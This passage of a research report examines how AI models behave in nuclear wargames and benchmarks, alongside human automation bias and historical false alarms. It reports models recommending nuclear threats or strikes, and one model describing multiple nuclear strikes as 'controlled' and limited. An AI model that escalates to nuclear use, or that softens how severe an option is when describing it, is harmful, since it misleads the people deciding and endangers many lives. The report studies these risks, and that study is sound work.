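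League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim their results are conclusive. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting the models write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. But the third version also had free-form moves, so models can evidently resort to nuclear weapons without a menu that offers them.

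Payne's scoring may also have encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that made the more forceful move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded as much. Threats of a strategic strike also counted for much less until one side had used nuclear weapons, so a player who wanted such threats to count had a reason to do so. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn these incentives.

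The rules did not force players to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game ran for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Both the model and the game seem to affect escalation, but the published games don't show how much each contributes.

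### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose keeping the scenario and model version fixed while varying who sets the goals and whether moves are free-form or chosen from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. Sorting the existing games by these two factors shows which combinations are missing.

| | Players set their own goals | The game supplies goals or high stakes |
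|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
| Moves from a menu | None of these studies | Rivera and colleagues: rare nuclear use; *AI Arms and Influence*: nuclear use in nearly every game |

The games in different cells also used different models, scenarios and rules, so researchers can learn little about the effects of goals or menus by comparing them. They could estimate both effects if one model played the same crisis in all four cells.

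Researchers could test the role of training by comparing three copies of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files so that others can modify it. They would train each copy further on the same amount of text: the first on works on coercion and deterrence, the second on histories of de-escalation and of wars that ended short of victory, and the third on text unrelated to war. This would show whether such texts can shift a model's choices, although it would not reproduce the model's original training.

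Testing three copies under each of the four conditions would make 12 combinations. Running each combination 50 times, for a total of 600 runs, would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points between games with and without assigned goals, or between games with menus and games with free-form moves. Raters who did not know which version they were reading would rate every move on the same severity scale. The scoring rule would stay the same in all 600 runs, and later runs could test a rule that did not reward the more forceful side.

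If Panda and Reddie are right, the copy trained on de-escalation should be more restrained in all four conditions. If League and Dawson are right, an assigned goal should raise nuclear use in all three copies. The causes could also combine. For example, the assigned goal might lead to nuclear use only in the copy trained on coercion.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In a multi-turn game, a model's choices depend on both its initial inclination and its opponent's moves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the company Scale AI, uses separate questions instead. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, stopping another state's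 nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons.

In each escalation scenario, the model must recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers put different real states in the decision-maker's place and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. The scenarios have no correct answers, and the main measure of escalation is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear force.

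This rate ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

| Model | Gave the same escalation answer all five times | Chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
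| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

An officer who asked a model one of these questions only once could therefore get a nuclear threat, while a colleague who asked the same question got a milder answer. Part of this variation comes from a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, which the researchers left fairly high. A lower setting would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

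The nuclear-option rate depended more on which state was making the decision than on the added pressure. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This may reflect differences in doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other models showed no significant change.

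For a sample of the benchmark's prompts, the researchers also added "None of the above" and let the models propose something else. The models took that option in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four topics, they made 40 proposals, which mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Only one had a nuclear element. The menu does not seem to have kept the models from expressing very different preferences, at least in single questions.

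Nuclear use looks much rarer in these results than in Payne's, partly because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it, which is half of Payne's 95 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from his scenarios, his scoring and the way each side reacted to the other. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation.

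Models that were forceful on one subject were not always forceful on another, so a test of crisis behaviour alone would not show how forceful a model is on other subjects. Gemini, for example, recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers to crisis questions but refused to cooperate in 69 per cent of its answers on arms control.

The benchmark's results, like Payne's, apply to particular versions of these models, and developers had replaced most of those versions by October 2026. Newer models may be more restrained or less so, and each would need its own test.

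### Can models replace human participants?

*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with people, which none of those studies did. The 214 human players had academic, intelligence, military and government backgrounds. They played in 48 teams, advising an American president about an invented crisis in 2026. In the first move, an aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned a response. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total, none of them nuclear.

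The researchers gave the same briefing to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. Each model wrote a discussion among six invented team members, then the team's choices. Each final comparison used 80 simulated games.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Aggressive in the second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive in the second move after a de-escalatory first move |
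|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams, the comparison could easily miss moderate differences. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the two newer models to open fire on the Chinese boats. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

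The models responded to some features of the scenario as people did. Neither the experts nor any of the models changed their choices significantly when told that the weapon was more or less accurate, but all of them reacted to whether China wanted to escalate. A researcher might therefore use a model to guess which parts of a scenario are worth testing on people.

The simulated teams were much less convincing as groups. Their members made short statements, rarely disagreed and mostly ignored what others had said, even when the instructions required them to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. Such players would be unlikely to reproduce two results seen among real people. Punitive attitudes strongly predicted support for a strike in the Iran survey, and one team in the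 cyber-nuclear wargame removed its leader over nuclear use.

Running a model more times gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour but doesn't make that behaviour more like a person's. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of officers would launch in some scenario and that a model launches 40 per cent of the time. A thousand runs would give an estimate of 40 per cent with a margin of error of about 3 points, which is 20 points too high for the officers.

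To find such a bias, researchers need human results to compare with the model's. The cyber-nuclear wargame would suit this because many human teams have already played it. However, its results are public, so a model might reproduce them from its training data. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic games where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. Researchers would have to change the scenario enough to prevent this and have some new human teams play the changed version.

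Replacing one side with a model can also change how the people on the other side behave. In a Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), Americans playing China were willing to act more aggressively against a US National Security Council run by AI than against one run by people.

Panda and Reddie object to the idea of a wargame without people. They define wargaming as a way of studying human judgement, so a game between models provides data only about models. They would rather use models to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, help the organisers judge unusual moves and search the notes afterwards for patterns. League and Dawson agree that these uses are valuable and that games between models reveal more about models than about people. But they want the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, because they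 expect people and AI to make some future decisions together. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "wargame", and neither side claims that Payne's results predict what human leaders would do.

### From a model's answer to a leader's decision

The studies of what models would advise also leave people out. A model's inclination can affect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) only through the question somebody asks it, how software or staff present the answer, and what the leader does with it. Any of these steps could strengthen or cancel the inclination.

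The same model can give very different answers depending on how it is asked. An officer who asks how to end a crisis without nuclear use may get a different list of options from one who asks how to win before a deadline. An organisation could fix the wording in advance, forbid staff to assign the model a goal, or ask the same question several times and show how often the answers disagreed. Developers add instructions, documents and tools before they deliver a system, so it may behave differently from the model that researchers tested.

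A model's description of its move could make an extreme option sound moderate. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned that move into all-out nuclear war. A leader who read only the description might not realise how severe the option was compared with the others available.

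Depending on how people respond, a model that gives wrong advice less often could cause more launches. Suppose one model wrongly recommends a strike in ten of every hundred false alarms, and a more cautious one in two. In Burga's experiment, wrong advice from an AI with a perfect record raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points. If that applied to both models, the first would cause about 2.3 extra launches per hundred false alarms and the second about 0.5. But people would see the first model fail more often, and in Burga's small sample, an AI that had already failed once had almost no effect on launches. If users learned to ignore the first model in the same way, the cautious model would cause more extra launches, because people would still trust it when it was wrong.

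Nobody appears to have tested whether the differences between the models in these studies persist when a person makes the decision. The benchmark's published data include all of its models' answers. As a first test, other researchers could give officers the same scenario and randomly assign each officer a recommendation from one of the more forceful models, one from a more restrained model, or none.

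## What the results can show about a real crisis

Experiments on AI advice can support four kinds of conclusion, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The advice changed people's choices in the study | Random assignment, crises that differ only in the advice, and enough participants |
| A particular cause explains the change, such as trust in machines | Extra groups that rule out other causes, such as one that gets the same advice from a human |
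| The advice would push real leaders in the same direction | Similar results with other people, scenarios and levels of stress, and real incidents that fit them |
| The effect would be about as large in a real crisis | Measurements of the people and procedures involved, or proof that simulated and real behaviour match in size |

Tao Burga's experiment offers moderate evidence for the first conclusion, since a false warning from a previously reliable AI raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points. It cannot support the second, because it had no human adviser for comparison. A thousand more similar participants would make the estimate more precise for people like them, but the effect on a president could still be 2 points, 40 points or negative. The best outside evidence comes from incidents in which people with real responsibilities had to decide whether to believe a machine.

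### NORAD's false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, analysed data from satellites and radars and passed the results to other command posts. Its officers had no AI adviser in 1979 and 1980, but they had only minutes to decide whether an attack shown by a computer was real.

In October 1979 a radar on the West Coast picked up a falling rocket body and reported it as a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, joined the emergency call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing the secretary of defense into the call but decided against it because no second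 radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The false attack of 9 November 1979 looked far more realistic, because a test scenario had appeared on NORAD's live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw that the attack did not match the data they received directly from the sensors. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had found none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display.

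According to Brown, officers conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. But according to another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared on its screens. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

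On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020 missiles from another source. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and a faulty chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and found that every command post recognised the error within minutes (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

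In the US Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. Yet within two minutes Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. It gave the same order when the fault returned on 6 June.

In Burga's experiment, people who had seen the AI fail seemed to stop following it. Three days after a much more dramatic failure, Strategic Air Command responded exactly as before, but its officers had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of a missile attack, so their response does not show that they still trusted the display. Afterwards, the command told duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

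These incidents are mostly evidence against automation bias at the highest levels. Officers took precautions, but none of the false alarms led to a missile attack conference, the call that brings in the president. It is less clear that officers would do as well with AI. The numbers in 1980 made no sense, whereas Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs. The 1979 test scenario is therefore a better guide to AI errors. Officers detected that error by checking sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computer, which they could not do if software merged all the data first.

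Political conditions also helped. Scott Sagan, who has studied these incidents, believes that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or serious tension with Moscow could have made officials jumpier, according to the National Security Archive. In March 1980, the Soviets launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one looked as if it might hit an area that included Alaska and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but officers still had to work out whether it was an attack.

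### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Conventional warfare includes cases where people made the wrong choice. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats. Its Aegis combat system reportedly showed the plane at about 12,000 feet and climbing. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had first told the public that the plane was at 7,500 feet and descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues treat the incident as a case of people rejecting correct computer output.

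Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history, gives a more complicated account. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and matched it to the airliner. The computer then gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, his crew said the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident*, which analyzes the swapped numbers, presents them only as a possible explanation for the confusion.

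If Cox is right, the crew ignored correct data about the airliner partly because they trusted a number that no longer referred to it. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, also relied on Aegis too much. He correctly concluded that the plane was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and emitted none of a fighter's signals, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its far more advanced radar, had better information.

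The fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are clearer evidence of over-reliance. But it was established practice for the units to leave the system on its automated settings, so the accidents don't show how many operators would have trusted it if given the choice.

### What selection and hindsight do to these cases

Nobody can calculate a rate of automation bias from famous incidents. Suppose missile crews accept 1,000 correct identifications from a machine and two wrong ones. Investigators study the two that killed someone, so a reader who knows only those cases will think crews should have overruled the machine every time. Nuclear false alarms have the opposite selection bias. People can study them only because they ended harmlessly, so the record was bound to make officers look good at spotting errors.

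Many incidents also went unrecorded or stayed secret. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications equipment might produce false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of these faults before June 1980. The memo *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes an alarm that NORAD traced to a computer mistake within seven minutes. The government did not fully declassify the memo until 2013.

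Hindsight makes the right clue look obvious. In October 1979 the missing second radar track suggested that the warning was false, but it could also have meant that one radar had missed a real missile. If a submarine had attacked while officers waited for confirmation, investigators would probably have condemned the patience that now looks wise. Officials also had reasons to present their own system favourably. Brown told Carter that they should be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

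### Would leaders rely on AI less or more?

Burga lists reasons why automation bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis than in his experiment. The incidents and other research provide a rough test of these reasons.

High stakes may make people try harder without making them more accurate. If people follow an AI to save effort, we would expect them to check it more carefully when millions of lives depend on the answer. The NORAD officers did check quickly, but the Vincennes crew misread their displays even though they believed their own lives were in danger.

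Burga cites research suggesting that senior decision-makers are more reluctant than the public to use or condone nuclear weapons. In the Israeli targeting study, personnel also became warier of AI advice when a strike threatened more civilians. Both findings suggest fewer launches in a real crisis. But a leader who refuses to strike may still put bombers on alert, and a study that records only launches would miss that risk.

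Having several advisers helps if they have separate information and speak up. In June 1980, officers at different command posts could compare what they saw, and the differences exposed the error. Carlson's silence shows that this safeguard fails when each adviser assumes that someone else has a better system.

Burga expects time pressure and mental overload to increase automation bias. The Navy's investigation of the Vincennes blamed the psychological stress of combat for the crew's misreadings, and Dotterway (1992) notes in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* that studies of the incident had centred on stress. Yet the crew departed from what the computer showed. Stress may instead make people worse at reading a display, so that they hold on to what they already believe. If so, they would follow an AI that confirmed their fears and ignore one that contradicted them.

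No published experiment appears to have varied stress and AI advice together in a nuclear scenario. The Nuclear Biscuit had a siren and a countdown but no AI adviser, while Burga gave everyone the same time limit. Researchers could give some participants two minutes and others ten, with and without AI advice. A larger effect of the advice in the two-minute groups would support Burga's expectation, at least for time pressure.

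Burga's participants had seen the AI succeed only four times, whereas officers in a real crisis may have seen it perform well for years. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The review is better evidence than any single accident, although the experiments it covered were far shorter than a military career.

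Warning officers in 1979 were used to imperfect sensors. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, about events such as natural heat sources and changes to the sensors. An AI that filtered out most of these events would save work but also deprive officers of daily practice in doubting the system.

Participants in Burga's experiment could see all 25 indicators behind the AI's assessment, and most rejected its advice to launch. A real system might draw on thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to check. An officer could then doubt its conclusion in general but would have no particular reason to reject it. This is probably the strongest argument that officers in a real crisis could rely on AI more than the participants did.

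These reasons do not show whether a real effect would be larger or smaller than Burga's. It is more useful to ask which safeguards a particular command centre has, because an officer with separate sensor data is in a very different position from one who sees only the AI's conclusion.

### The dispute over wargames as predictors

Researchers also disagree about whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour in a crisis. Rautenbach thinks wargame results carry over to the real world better than survey or interview results. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) likewise stresses the ecological validity of wargames, meaning how closely they resemble real situations.

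A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objects that game designers can confront players with consequences but cannot reproduce the stress of a decision that might destroy cities. Concluding that players would think and behave like policymakers is therefore still a leap. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, accepts that games about combat reveal military problems but doubts their value for studying deterrence and escalation.

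In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) points to many games that proved useful for training, buying equipment and planning wars. In retrospect, many of them also contained major errors, and he infers that current games have similar flaws. A game can prepare officers well even if its outcome is wrong, so its success in training does not show that it predicts decisions.

There is almost no evidence from real nuclear decisions to compare with a game's results. In the cyber-nuclear wargame, teams without a cyber weapon never used nuclear weapons. That is consistent with the fact that no state has used one in war since 1945, but players who were cautious for different reasons than real leaders would have produced the same result.

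PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's educational site, takes a more modest position that the evidence supports better. It says wargames can help explain how and why players reached an outcome, but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. If several teams launch because their intelligence adviser left out a caveat, staff at a command centre can check whether their own procedures allow the same omission, even without knowing how often real advisers would make it.

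A stronger test is possible for warning officers, who deal with ambiguous signals every day. A military could put them through simulated alerts and compare their decisions with records of decisions in similar real alerts. If officers took much longer or asked for more evidence in the real cases, researchers would know which way the simulator's results are biased. This comparison would be better evidence than the simulator's resemblance to real conditions alone, though it would not validate a simulated presidential decision.

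### What participants suspect and what they lack

Participants in a study may guess its purpose. In Burga's test crisis, the AI suddenly warned of an attack that the indicators did not support. Some participants may have suspected a trick and rejected the advice in order to pass the test, while others may have launched because they thought the researcher expected it. Researchers can ask about such suspicions afterwards, and can vary other features of the crisis so that the AI doesn't stand out as the subject of the study.

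Participants also know that nobody will die. Some may launch out of curiosity or to finish sooner. If this raises the launch rate by five percentage points both with and without AI advice, both rates are too high, but the difference between them is still correct. The estimated effect of the advice is wrong if the lack of consequences affects one group more, for example because people would check an AI's warning carefully only in a real crisis. Paying participants for accuracy might make them try harder, but it can't reproduce the fear of killing millions.

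Because current procedures are secret, a researcher may unknowingly let one person decide what in reality requires two confirmations, and the study could then overstate the risk of a launch. It could also understate the risk of an alert if the researcher leaves out an automatic precaution like Strategic Air Command's.

Scripted AI gives every participant the same advice, but the researcher decides how convincing that advice is. A deployed system might report much greater certainty of an attack than Burga's 67 per cent, or might make errors so obvious that anyone would notice. With a script, researchers can measure how people respond to a particular error, but not how often a real system would make it.

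### Why a launch rate is not a probability of war

Burga's 31 per cent is the share of people with a reliable AI who chose to launch after a false warning. To estimate how much an AI adviser adds to the risk of an accidental launch, one also has to know how often such a situation would arise:

added risk = chance that a false alarm reaches the leader × chance that the AI endorses it × change in launch probability caused by the AI

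Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a false alarm reaching the leader in a given year is 1 in 100. Suppose also that the AI endorses one in ten such alarms, and that its endorsement raises the probability of a launch by 20 percentage points. The added risk of a launch is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000 a year.

An experiment like Burga's mainly helps estimate the last factor. His 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 41 percentage points would put the added risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,400 a year if the other two figures were right, but they are guesses. If false alarms reached the leader ten times as often as assumed, the added risk would be ten times as high, and recruiting more participants would not reveal the error.

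There is little historical evidence on the first factor. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats in the same 18 months, in addition to the routine ones. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officials, and none led to a missile attack conference. With so few cases, even if half of all such events reached the president, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the four would.

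The formula also leaves out the false alarms that AI would remove. In one example, 100 false alarms would all reach a leader without AI. The AI endorses ten and identifies the other 90 as false. An endorsement again adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a launch. The table shows the expected number of launches for two invented rates at which the leader would launch without AI.

| Use of the AI | Leader launches in 5% of false alarms without AI | Leader launches in 1% of false alarms without AI |
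|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Leader ignores the AI when it rejects an alarm | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Officers stop 40 of the 90 alarms that the AI rejects | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Officers stop all 90 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

If the leader would otherwise launch in 5 per cent of cases, the AI leaves the risk of an accidental launch unchanged when officers use it to stop 40 alarms, and lowers the risk when they stop more. If the leader would launch in only 1 per cent, the AI raises the risk even when officers stop every alarm that it correctly rejects. Whether an AI adviser makes an accidental launch less likely therefore depends heavily on how often people would make the wrong decision without one.

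These figures omit some important effects. An AI that helps officers stop false alarms may also persuade them to dismiss a real attack. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms could have the same result. New equipment can also cause false alarms, as NORAD's message for testing its lines did. And an alert can be dangerous even without a launch. After the 1980 incidents, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own, and one official would not rule it out.

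### Rare errors, ethics and secrecy

An error can be too rare to appear in an experiment and still be unacceptable in a nuclear system. If 3,000 independent trials produce no wrongful launch, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. They would need about 23,500 people in each group, more warning officers than anyone could recruit, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an AI had doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

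Testing the same officers many times would produce more data, but they would come to expect false warnings. A real officer may deal with thousands of routine events before a serious one. Researchers can instead look for weak points by studying more common mistakes, such as accepting an assessment without opening the sensor data, but they would have to assume that these mistakes lead to the rare ones.

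The most realistic experiment would convince serving officers that a real attack was under way, and no ethics board should allow it. People might suffer lasting distress, and forces might move in ways that another state could see. The false alarm of November 1979 came close to being such an experiment by accident. It prompted the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to write to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD then required anyone connecting the test computer to the main system to coordinate in advance and warn everyone concerned. That rule makes tests safer, but it also means participants know the attack is not real.

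Secrecy limits what outside researchers can learn from experiments on real warning officers. Researchers with security clearances could run such experiments using current procedures, and governments may already have done so without publishing the results. A government could release the size of the effect and the number of officers tested while keeping the scenario secret. Outside researchers would then have an estimate for real officers, but they could not check whether the false warning was hard to recognise or whether the control group had seen the same evidence.
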